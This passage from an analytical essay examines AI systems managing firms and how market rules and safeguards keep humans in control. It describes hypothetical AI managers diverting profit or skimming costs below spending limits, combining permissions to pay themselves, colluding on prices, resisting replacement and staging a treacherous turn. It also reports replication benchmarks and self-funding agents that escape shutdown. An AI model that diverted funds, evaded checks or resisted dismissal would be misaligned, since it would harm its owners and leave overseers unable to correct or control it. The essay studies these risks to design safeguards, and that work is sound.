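| Half | $259,000 | $128,000 |
| 90% | $122,000 | $105,000 |
| All | $100,000 | $100,000 |

An owner who takes 90% receives about $197,000 over the decade. An owner who takes nothing has a much richer firm, but all of that wealth is in accounts the manager can spend from.

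The payout matters much more when returns are high. After ten years at a 5% return, retaining everything leaves the manager with about 1.5 times as much money as a 90% payout does. At 20%, it leaves five times as much. But few businesses can earn 20% for ten years on a growing sum. If the label firm used its profit to produce more labels, it would push down the price of the labels it already sold. Long before the tenth year, it would probably have more cash than it could profitably use.

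### Spare cash and the manager's own projects

In 1986, Michael Jensen, who co-wrote *Theory of the Firm*, called this surplus free cash flow. It is the cash left over once a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital, the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. The owners would be better off if the firm paid this cash out to them, but Jensen argued that managers tend to spend it because a bigger firm gives them more power and often more pay.

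His main example was the American oil industry. After oil prices soared in the 1970s, the companies had more cash than they could profitably spend on drilling. They kept exploring for oil despite poor returns and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the parent company of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon went into office equipment. Such spending can leave owners worse off even when the accounts show a profit. If investors can earn 10% elsewhere and a manager puts $1 million into a venture that earns 4%, the firm reports a profit of $40,000 a year, but its owners are $60,000 a year worse off than if they had received the money and invested it elsewhere.

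Part of this account fits an AI manager well. The label firm in the table retains about $1.2 million a year but has little use for the money because it needs no new premises or machinery, so most of it is free cash flow in Jensen's sense.

This motive fits an AI manager less well, because an AI draws no salary and gains nothing from running a famous company. It might send the owner every spare dollar if she told it to. The agents in Andon Labs' trials didn't hoard cash, and several wasted it. Jensen's problem would arise only if the AI had an aim that more money would serve. Arbel and colleagues give one reason to expect such aims, and the way developers train models is another, but neither shows how common such aims are.

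The sole owner of a label firm is also in a stronger position than Jensen's shareholders, because she can demand a payout whenever she likes. But it is hard for her to know how much to demand, because the AI manager can always say that the firm needs a reserve for a bad year, and it may be right.

Jensen's favourite remedy was debt. A firm that has borrowed heavily must pay interest, and its lenders can force it into bankruptcy if it doesn't. Debt therefore takes cash away from an AI manager whatever its motives, but also makes the firm more likely to fail when sales drop.

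### What the money can lawfully buy

The most obvious purchase is computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the developer MiniMax, which says that one of its models can work for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, the $619,000 fund could keep 70 agents running continuously for a year.

An AI manager could also pay people, as Luna did. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where AI agents can hire humans for physical jobs. They find it troubling that people might end up working to keep a machine in business. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp could reward subordinate AIs by letting them spend a small share of its resources on their own goals. The company would then be deliberately funding goals its owner had not chosen.

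The manager could also use revenue to make suppliers loyal, by paying early, signing long contracts or placing orders in advance. A supplier that makes half its sales to the firm has good reason to keep the manager happy, and may hesitate to tell the owner about anything odd.

With more money, the manager could have the firm buy other firms. A bare majority of the votes is normally enough for control, so the firm could spend $619,000 to control companies worth about $1.2 million. If those companies bought majorities in others, the firm would control still more with the same money, as the Van Sweringen brothers did with their railways.

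Companies can also buy political influence. In the United States, they can hire lobbyists and spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that isn't coordinated with a candidate. A label firm could pay for advertisements against Ohio's proposal to ban AI managers. Its owner might also want this if she was pleased with her AI manager.

A change of purpose is hard to see because well-run firms make all of these purchases too, and the invoice looks the same whether a purchase serves the owner or the AI. Suppose the manager rents extra computing capacity for the Christmas rush on a one-year contract. The decision is sensible and the bill is accurate. In February, when the capacity would otherwise stand idle, the manager can use it for something else at no extra cost.

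A manager's reluctance to pay out profits isn't clear evidence of a problem. Under Warren Buffett, Berkshire Hathaway paid a single dividend, in 1967, and its shareholders did very well because he invested the money better than they could have. An AI manager that intended to invest profits for the owner's benefit and one that intended never to return the money could behave identically for years, until the owner asked for a large payment.

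### Agents that pay their own way

So far the money has belonged to a firm with a human owner. Qu and colleagues consider an AI system that could support itself without one, which they call a self-sovereign agent. They define it by four properties:

- Operational independence means that it can carry out tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy means that it can earn, manage and spend enough to keep operating without a fixed human sponsor.
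- Persistence means that it can continue on other computers, so that no single company or person could easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability means that it can change its strategies or tools when conditions change.

The properties build up over four levels. At Level 1, an agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor pays for everything and can stop it at any time. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs, but it still depends on a particular host, so shutting down that host can disable it however much money it has. At Level 3, it can replicate by setting up working copies of itself elsewhere. At Level 4, it can also revise its own methods and code.

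Level 2 begins when the agent breaks even:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and C is the cost of running the agent over the same period. That cost includes the model's computing, outside tools, storage, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition is self-funding.

An agent's failed attempts can determine whether it makes a profit. If an agent takes on freelance jobs that pay $40 each and every attempt costs it $2, it breaks even when clients accept 5% of its work. At the 2.5% success rate in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, it would bring in $1 for every $2 it spent, and at 10% it would bring in $4. Success rates have probably risen since that test in 2025, and fairly small improvements could make an unprofitable agent profitable.

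Qu and colleagues also mention an agent whose builder says it published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. If it had run nonstop at MiniMax's figure of a dollar an hour, its computing would have cost $168, leaving about $32. The earnings and the hourly cost describe different systems, and the builder is the only source for the earnings, so the example shows at most that very low earnings might cover an agent's computing costs.

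Luna fails the break-even test because its San Francisco shop has lost money. The label firm's AI manager passes easily, since its firm takes in $9,000 a day more than its operating costs. Although this manager has no way to persist without its owner, the profit changes what she must do to stop it. An AI that runs at a loss eventually stops if its owner stops paying for it, but one that runs a profitable firm doesn't need her money and will keep going until she acts to stop it.

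In Qu and colleagues' analysis, each agent pursues an objective that its developer chose, such as earning steady revenue, and may change only its methods. The developer might let the agent keep everything it earns, share one fund with it, or have it pass on part of any surplus above a reserve, much like a dividend. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

Even an agent with a fixed goal could cause harm. If spam or phishing paid better than honest work, an agent that adjusted its methods to raise revenue might gradually adopt them. Qu and colleagues think that good training would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

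Qu and colleagues concede that nobody has built a fully self-sovereign agent. There is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and few tests compare what an agent earns with what it costs to run. Small errors early in a long task can grow until the work is useless. When agents try to improve their own instructions or memory, they sometimes get worse at things they could already do. Qu and colleagues do not expect larger models alone to solve these problems. Partial examples exist, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Most depend on a single source of income, typically novelty cryptocurrencies.

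They reply that an agent need not be good at everything. It could survive on one narrow kind of work, or work only when the work paid. That is reasonable, but a single rival or a change in one website's rules could put an agent with one narrow source of income out of business.

### What tests of replication have found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities such an agent would need. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model, running the copy on another computer and keeping it running.

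The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did worst at setting up copies and keeping them running, and best at obtaining computing power and money, which are the abilities an AI manager inside a firm would mostly need.

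The tasks are simplified, and some use imitation payment services and cloud providers. The AI Security Institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It explained in April 2025 that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate itself. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that no model in these tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

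Models have improved since then. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that stronger models can now complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes another experiment, against weakly defended computers, in which the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The models did not have to cover their costs by selling anything in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about the break-even condition.

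### Customers, banks and theft

An AI that supports itself by trade needs repeat customers and a bank that will deal with it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents have trouble using ordinary banks because they have no human identity. Similarly, Arbel and colleagues argue that a model that has copied itself out of its developer's control would be "effectively unbanked", because anyone selling computing power would prefer a customer they could sue. They compare a copied model without resources to DNA in a test tube.

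These obstacles hardly affect the AI manager of an existing firm, because the firm already has a bank account, regular customers and the legal capacity to make contracts, all of which the manager can use. Revenue is therefore more likely to serve an unintended goal in an ordinary company with an inattentive owner than when an AI trades on its own. However, the company's human owner can close the account.

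Theft might also make money faster than trade. A $100,000 fund with a 20% annual return earns $20,000 in its first year, and a successful fraud could make more in an afternoon. AI systems are becoming much better at breaking into computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, took over a well-defended simulated company network.

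The victim of a large theft looks for the money, while a shop's weekly income surprises nobody. An AI that planned far ahead could therefore have good reason to prefer running a shop, while one that didn't might steal and be caught, which would at least reveal the problem early. Running a business can also involve dishonesty, as it did in Andon Labs' simulations.

### How competition shrinks the fund

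Competition limits what any one firm can retain. In the label market, with a marginal cost of $5, each extra seller brings down both the price and the total profit:

| Sellers | Price of a label | Daily profit per firm | Daily profit of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.50 | $56,250 | $56,250 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $9,000 | $36,000 |
| 10 | $6.36 | $1,860 | $18,600 |
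| 20 | $5.71 | $510 | $10,200 |

With ten sellers, customers pay about half of what a monopolist would charge for labels, and each firm makes about 3% of the monopolist's profit, so its AI manager has much less money to divert. The AI's supplier may reduce that profit further by raising its fees.

Collusion has the opposite effect. If the agents of four firms hold the price at $12.50, each firm's daily profit rises from $9,000 to about $14,060. An owner pleased with those results has less reason to ask questions, and her manager has more money to spend.

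Arbel and colleagues expect competition to remove badly run A-corps as well. If an A-corp's AI managers have conflicting aims, they will waste the company's money fighting over it until the company cannot pay for computing. The survivors would be companies whose AIs pursue a consistent set of goals. Those would generally be the goals of the AIs at the top, but as long as the company stays profitable, nothing in this process makes them match the owner's.

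Competition also does less to limit diversion through costs. A monopolist in the label market spends $37,500 a day on production, so a manager that skimmed 1% of that would get $375, enough to run 15 agents around the clock at a dollar an hour. With 20 sellers, each manager skimming 1% would get only about $36 a day, enough to run one agent. But more people buy labels at the lower price, so the 20 firms together spend more on production than the monopolist, and 1% of their spending is $714 a day. If all 20 managers were copies of one model with the same unintended goal, they would together divert almost twice as much money to it as the monopolist's manager would.

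## Which rules and structures keep prices low and humans in control

Competition reduces both the money an AI manager can divert and the money an owner can spend on checking. Most proposed safeguards would cost a label firm a few cents a label or less. Human review costs far more, so it is the safeguard a firm has most reason to drop when its competitors do without it.

### What human review adds to the price

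At 50 cents a label, human oversight raises an automated firm's marginal cost from $5 to $5.50. That is still far below the $10 that a label cost when people translated it. For a firm selling 3,000 labels a day, the money pays for nearly eight checkers, who can read about a quarter of the AI manager's 5,000 daily decisions. The effect on the market depends on who has to pay:

| Firms paying for oversight, out of four | Price of a label | Daily profit of a firm that pays | Daily profit of a firm that doesn't |
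|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.00 | – | $9,000 |
| One | $8.10 | $6,760 | $9,610 |
| All four | $8.40 | $8,410 | – |

A firm that adopts oversight alone gives up $2,240 a day, about a quarter of its profit. If a law requires oversight at all four firms, each gives up only $590 a day. Buyers then pay $8.40, compared with $8 without oversight and $12 before automation. Under full competition, a firm could not adopt oversight alone, because its rivals would charge $5 and it would lose money at any price below $5.50.

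Buyers could also preserve the safeguard by paying more for it. If they will pay an extra 50 cents for a label from a firm with human checkers, that firm can charge $8.50 and earn $9,000 a day as before. But buyers can't tell from a label whether anybody checked the manager's payments, so they would need an inspector they trusted.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that competition will push firms towards skipping checks on automated work. More computing power and accumulated knowledge make it cheaper to automate a task, but checking the work gets more expensive because the results of longer tasks take longer to appear and the experts who can judge them are scarce. Chatbots and image generators caught on early partly because users can judge the output with almost no effort. Cheap and reliable AI checkers might reverse the trend towards skipping checks.

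*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose owners pay for verification to reduce how much AI agents divert. If diversion harms only the firm itself, owners left to themselves verify too much, and a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. This is because when all firms verify more, they also produce more and bid up wages, which lowers the return each owner expected. In the model, verification of intensity *s* costs κs²/2, where κ is a constant, so doubling the intensity quadruples the cost.

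The answer changes when diversion adds to a risk that everybody shares, because each firm's checking then also protects people outside it. Society then gains if firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification, even where adding checks without cutting capacity would not be worthwhile. For a label firm, this would mean running fewer agents and watching them more closely. The case for compulsory review is therefore stronger for a firm that could damage a power grid than for one that might overpay for label paper.

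### Limits on what the manager can spend

The cheapest safeguard is a bank account that blocks payments above a limit unless a human approves them. If the limit is $5,000, ten payments a week exceed it, and the owner spends 20 minutes on each, her time costs about $80 a week at a checker's wage, or less than half a cent per label.

Several projects are building such limits for AI agents. In one example from *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, an agent that buys cloud computing has daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A person has to pass a biometric check to raise the budget, and can freeze the agent's spending in an emergency. In another example, a human reviews a large grocery order before the agent pays. *APEX* (2026) is a prototype that enforces daily budgets on agents that pay for online services one request at a time. It is designed for payments in ordinary money, such as those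 through India's UPI network, but its developers tested the rules without fully connecting the system to banks.

A daily budget stops a manager from avoiding a $500 threshold by making many $499 payments, because they all count towards the same total. But a manager could still divert small amounts steadily. The label firm spends about $15,000 a day on production, so its owner might set the budget at $16,000 to allow for busy days. A manager that skims 1% of costs could then take $150 a day without reaching the limit.

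An agent can also gain power without spending anything. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a free account can give an agent new access, and that a login can keep working after the payment for it is refunded. Two permissions can also be dangerous together even when each is within its own limit. A label firm might let one agent edit suppliers' bank details and another pay suppliers, but an agent with both permissions could pay itself. An owner therefore needs a list of the manager's accounts and permissions as well as its payments.

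### Paying out the profit

A compulsory payout limits the retained earnings that a manager can spend. In the earlier example of a fund earning 20% a year, paying out 90% of profit left the manager with $122,000 after ten years instead of $619,000. The rule adds nothing to the cost of producing a label, but it holds back firms that could have used the money to grow, especially new ones that cannot easily borrow.

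Some existing laws, written for reasons unrelated to AI, push companies to pay out profit. American real estate investment trusts generally have to distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to keep their tax status. The United States also taxes certain corporations 20% on profit they retain beyond the reasonable needs of the business. An AI manager could get around a tax like this by writing a business plan with large needs.

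Both rules also apply only to profit, so a manager can still take money through costs. A cash sweep, which banks already offer to companies, works better. Every night the bank moves any cash above a set balance, say $150,000 or ten days' production costs, to an account that only the owner controls. The sweep doesn't depend on the manager's bookkeeping, though it can't recover money the manager has already spent.

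### Practising the manager's replacement

The owner of an ordinary company can already dismiss its manager, whether human or software. But the threat of dismissal is weak if dismissing the manager would cost her $126,000, as in the earlier example.

Regular drills could make the threat of dismissal credible. Four times a year, the owner locks the manager out for a day and runs the firm with a model from another developer. If the substitute earns only half the usual profit, the four drills cost $18,000 a year, or just under 2 cents a label. If practice cuts the interruption after a real dismissal from two weeks to one day, the cost of dismissal falls to $9,000. Spread over a year, that is about $25 a day, so the owner would have reason to replace any manager that cost her more than that. Without the drills, the threshold would be about $345 a day.

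Drills also reveal practical problems, such as a supplier who deals only with an email address that the manager controls. They would not reveal how a manager behaves when it expects to be replaced permanently, because it could recognise a drill and cooperate. Anthropic has changed the model running its office shop more than once and the business improved, so a small shop can survive a change of manager. The trial did not test whether the outgoing model would resist.

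### Audits and automatic enforcement

An independent auditor can compare the manager's records with statements from the bank and the suppliers. An audit costing $22,000 a year would add about 2 cents to the cost of each label at a firm selling 3,000 a day, and about 20 cents at a firm a tenth of that size.

Many countries require audits of larger companies, but they often measure size partly by the number of employees. A British private company is generally exempt if it meets two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. A firm without staff always meets the third, so it could have £100 million in sales and remain exempt if it kept its assets below the limit, which is easy for a business that rents its computing. The rule makes an audit less likely for a fully automated firm, even though such a firm is harder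 for its owner to observe than an ordinary one.

Software could check continuously instead of once a year. In their simulated markets, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used one program to look for signs of collusion in public data and another to impose penalties. The first applied fixed numerical thresholds and used no language model, so the sellers could not persuade it. The second recorded every decision in a log whose entries it could not change. Penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with suspension from the market.

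Over 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended sellers only 12 times. It turned down 244 further requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not gone on long enough. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models tested. By contrast, a written ban raised the average collusion score of a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale from 0 to 4.

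These results are encouraging for enforcement against collusion, which leaves traces in public market data. They are less relevant to a manager that diverts its own firm's money, because the evidence of that is in private invoices. The simulated authority could also collect every fine immediately, while a real one would face appeals, bankruptcies and sellers abroad.

### Liability and insurance

Both the form and the size of a penalty affect prices. The penalty in Garra's pricing experiment draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it, because each price increase adds to what the sellers may have to pay.

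Garra multiplied each seller's accumulated overcharge by the chance of detection and deducted the result from that seller's profit. By the end, agents with the prompt that had produced the highest prices charged only about 2.5% more than the competitive price. The penalty took less than 5% of their gross profit on average. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had recognised that a regulator was acting.

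A large penalty does little for the victims of an automated firm if no one can pay it. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem. If a label firm has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, a fair premium is $1,000 a year, or about a tenth of a cent per label. Riskier firms would pay more, and insurers could require spending limits and audits as a condition of cover.

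Shared models make such firms harder to insure. An insurer that covers 1,000 of them expects one claim a year if their failures are independent. If copies of the same flawed model manage all 1,000, the insurer might have no claims for many years and then owe $1 billion. It would need large reserves or a government guarantee, and premiums would have to cover the cost of either.

Qu and colleagues say that if the law let victims sue an agent that supports itself, it could also require the agent to carry insurance or post a bond, and courts could freeze or seize its funds. They worry that full legal personhood would let people release a harmful agent and disclaim responsibility. They therefore argue that those who deploy an agent or profit from it should remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

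Their own analysis shows how this could fail. A self-funding agent would probably keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which nobody can disable at the protocol level. A developer who releases an agent anonymously, as an experiment or out of conviction, may not fear a lawsuit. Qu and colleagues therefore also suggest preventive measures, such as watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and checking for a human in sensitive transactions. These measures would also slow down honest automated firms.

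Existing law covers some of the harm that automated firms could cause. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and some kinds of property damage without proving that the producer was careless, but it would not help a supplier that an automated firm had not paid. Car owners commonly have to buy insurance, but Argentina's bill on automated companies does not require those companies to do so.

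### Proof of whom an agent acts for

A supplier who receives an order from an AI agent needs to know whose agent it is and whether it may spend the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures to show this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that a user's general instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate", and that the user then signs a "Cart Mandate" to approve a particular purchase. If the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the conditions exactly. For example, the owner of a label firm could sign an instruction to buy up to 100 rolls of paper a week at no more than $20 each.

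A signature does not show that the decision behind a purchase was sound. Aviv (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, notes that AP2 protects a transaction once it is signed, but not the earlier messages from other agents and tools that shaped it. No complete public deployment of AP2 was available to test, so Aviv built versions of it and demonstrated eight high-risk threats and defences against them. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* cites measurements in which a merchant's text steered an agent's choice and the resulting purchase still carried a valid signature. The same problem would arise with the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, where agents that accepted forged board minutes could still have signed every order correctly.

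Human approval has a similar gap. AP2 and a rival checkout protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe both improve the record of who authorised a purchase, but *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that neither specifies what evidence a person needs to see before approving one. An owner who sees only "Cloud services, $4,000, approve?" can refuse the purchase but doesn't have enough information to judge whether they should.

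### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company with human owners and AI managers that combines identity, permissions and liability. If the label firm were an A-corp, its owner would have to disclose her ownership when she set it up. She could sell the firm later, but the sale would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with a house.

The company would have its own private key, a secret code that lets its holder sign digital documents. The owner would give the key to the AI manager, which could then do anything the company may lawfully do. Every contract and payment would carry a certificate identifying the A-corp. Without a certificate, a contract or payment would not legally count as the company's act.

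The manager could issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. At the label firm, one agent might be allowed to read suppliers' prices but not place orders, a second to spend up to $100, and a third to approve refunds until Friday. The manager could revoke any token without affecting the others. A public registry would list the company's keys and could show each agent's limits. If an agent with a $10,000 limit sent a printer an order for $12,000, the transaction would fail, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

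An ordinary company can sometimes escape responsibility by showing that an employee acted outside his job. An A-corp would not have this defence, because the law would recognise the company but not the agents inside it. If the refund agent committed fraud, the victim could sue the A-corp and a court could seize its assets. An investigator could trace the signatures from the agent's token to the master key, and then to the human owner.

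The owner would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues argue that making people pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use this legal form. Courts could still hold the owner personally liable if she gave the company too little money for its risks, mixed its funds with hers or ordered the wrongdoing. If this proved too lenient, Arbel and colleagues would accept wider or even unlimited liability.

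They do not think A-corps would spread far enough voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer an agent that doesn't work through an A-corp. Other businesses would avoid checking whether an agent has an A-corp because checking costs money and might lose them a sale. The law would therefore have to require agents that take significant economic actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to verify that they do. A business that failed to check could share liability for the damage. A narrower version of the law would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

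Web browsers already use this technology to verify billions of certificates a day. Arbel and colleagues expect a check to take a fraction of a second, so the direct cost per label would be tiny. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software partly governs, but the A-corp is still a proposal. Whoever holds an A-corp's master key can spend everything, so an owner would need a way to cancel the key without the manager's cooperation, for example by applying to the registry in person.

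### Whether A-corps would respond to penalties

Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps would sort themselves into units that penalties could influence, even if nobody knew how many AIs they contained or what goals those AIs had.

An AI with the master key needs the company's money to reach its goals, so it has good reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. In one example, a copy of Claude instructed to book a flight to Istanbul holds the key, and another copy instructed to book one to Copenhagen requests access. The first can let the second compare prices for a car to the airport, then let it book the car, and extend its permissions as trust grows. If the first mistakenly gives a rival full control, the two will compete for the money until the company fails. In the companies that survive, a fine would set back goals shared by all the AIs in charge, so they would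 have reason to take precautions.

The argument is plausible for firms whose AIs have different aims and can tell who shares them. Arbel and colleagues concede that AIs may not know their own goals, let alone one another's. In that case, their argument depends on failed companies disappearing, which takes time and leaves creditors unpaid. A firm run entirely by copies of one model might also stabilize immediately around an unintended goal that every copy shares. Nobody has tested the argument on real companies.

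### An agent that waits, and an economy that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop obeying, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp could make this happen sooner by helping the AI accumulate money.

They reply that AIs would seek resources anyway, and that it is better for them to do so in companies that courts can see and close down. A lawful way to get rich also makes breaking the law less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from orderly trade would have reason to resist one that threatened it. And because AI managers would need to guard against their own disloyal agents, they might develop monitoring tools that humans could use on the managers.

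Visible assets help against an AI that misbehaves early or gradually. They help much less against the AI in the objection, which gives courts no reason to act until it is too late. Such an AI also doesn't have to choose between lawful wealth and rebellion, because it can get rich lawfully first and rebel later. Other A-corps would help only if they had different goals, which is doubtful if most of them rent the same few models.

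The other objection is that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy and leave humans with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. This might harm incentives less than taxing people does, since an AI may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors, require developers to train models in more varied ways, or let an A-corp grow only after it had a record of trustworthy conduct.

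These powers are real today, but the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would erode them, because companies can use their wealth to influence the governments meant to restrain them. A limit on size guards against this better than a tax does, because it takes effect before a company becomes powerful. But it could also protect established firms from competition, since newcomers have no track record to show.

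### Open markets and replaceable suppliers

Entry and supply affect what buyers pay more than oversight does. In the label market, competition among AI suppliers lowers the price from $12 to $8. That $4 saving is ten times what human review adds to the price when all four firms fund it. Collusion would cost buyers even more by raising the price to $12.50.

Adding a third seller in Garra's experiment lowered prices more than warnings or damages did. With the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the agents' average price fell from 1.73 to about 1.33. Garra cautions that a regulator cannot add a real seller to a market as easily as it can impose a fine. But it can remove obstacles to entry, such as exclusive contracts, and avoid creating new ones.

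A firm can replace its AI supplier only if it can move its records and check whether the new model does the job as well. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps with moving records by requiring cloud providers to let customers switch. Checking the new model can be harder. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that two services with identical technical interfaces are still not interchangeable if checking their output is expensive. A label firm that cannot tell good Finnish from bad, for example, will hesitate to leave a supplier it trusts. Better testing tools would therefore help it switch suppliers and supervise its manager.

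### Where low prices and human control conflict

Safeguards that cost every firm the same amount, whatever its size, can undo the benefits of entry. If a label firm's only overhead is $500 a day, the market has room for 20 firms and the price is $5.71. A rule that adds $1,500 a day to each firm's overhead leaves room for only nine and raises the price to $6.50. Each remaining firm then makes more than four times as much profit before overheads. If the rule instead costs 50 cents a label, 19 firms remain and the price is about $6.23.

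The table uses these examples and the four-firm label market, where the price without added safeguards is $8.

| Condition | Effect on prices | Effect on human control | In force or tested by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy entry | Lower, at $6.36 with ten sellers | Less profit for each manager to divert, but more pressure to cut checking | Third seller tested in simulation |
| Replaceable AI suppliers | Lower, at $8 instead of $12 | Owner can change managers more easily | EU cloud-switching rules in force |
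| Payout of profit | Little direct effect | Manager builds up less money | In force for some US companies, for other reasons |
| Spending limits and approvals | Under 1 cent a label | Large losses less likely, small diversions unaffected | Ordinary bank limits in use, agent versions at prototype stage |
| Replacement drills | About 2 cents a label | Threat of dismissal becomes credible | Model changes tried in a small shop, drills untested |
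| Independent audit | 2 cents a label, or 20 cents at a small firm | False records easier to find | In force for larger companies |
| Human review at every firm | 40 cents higher | People read about a quarter of decisions | Approval of purchases tried in a small shop |
| Compulsory insurance | Under 1 cent a label at low risk | Victims recover losses and insurers have reason to check | In force for cars, proposed for AI agents |
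| Penalties that grow with the overcharge | Lower if they prevent collusion | Little effect on hidden diversion | Tested in simulation |
| Verified identity | Very small direct cost | Links an agent's acts to a human | AP2 published, A-corp proposed |
| Flat compliance cost | Higher, at $6.50 instead of $5.71 | Fewer firms to supervise, each with more money | Common in existing regulation |

Market entry, replaceable suppliers and payout help both to keep prices low and to keep humans in control, so a government could promote them without deciding how dangerous AI managers are. But review raises prices a little wherever it applies, and competition leads firms to drop it where it is optional. A rule that required more review as a firm grew would burden new firms less, but an owner could avoid it by splitting a firm into smaller ones.

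A rule that every firm must hold $1 million in reserve would help the firm's victims but conflict with a payout rule, which tries to prevent the company from keeping that money. If the owner takes out all the money, however, a court has nothing to seize, and the A-corp's main deterrent disappears. The reserve would also cost the owner $60,000 a year if it earned 4% in a safe account when she could get 10% elsewhere. That is about 5 cents a label for a firm selling 3,000 a day and 55 cents for one selling 300.

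Holding the reserve with a bank or insurer would ease the conflict, because the manager could not spend the money and a court could still use it to pay victims. A company that lost its reserve would have to refill it before trading again, so the penalty would still matter to an AI that needed the company to stay in business.
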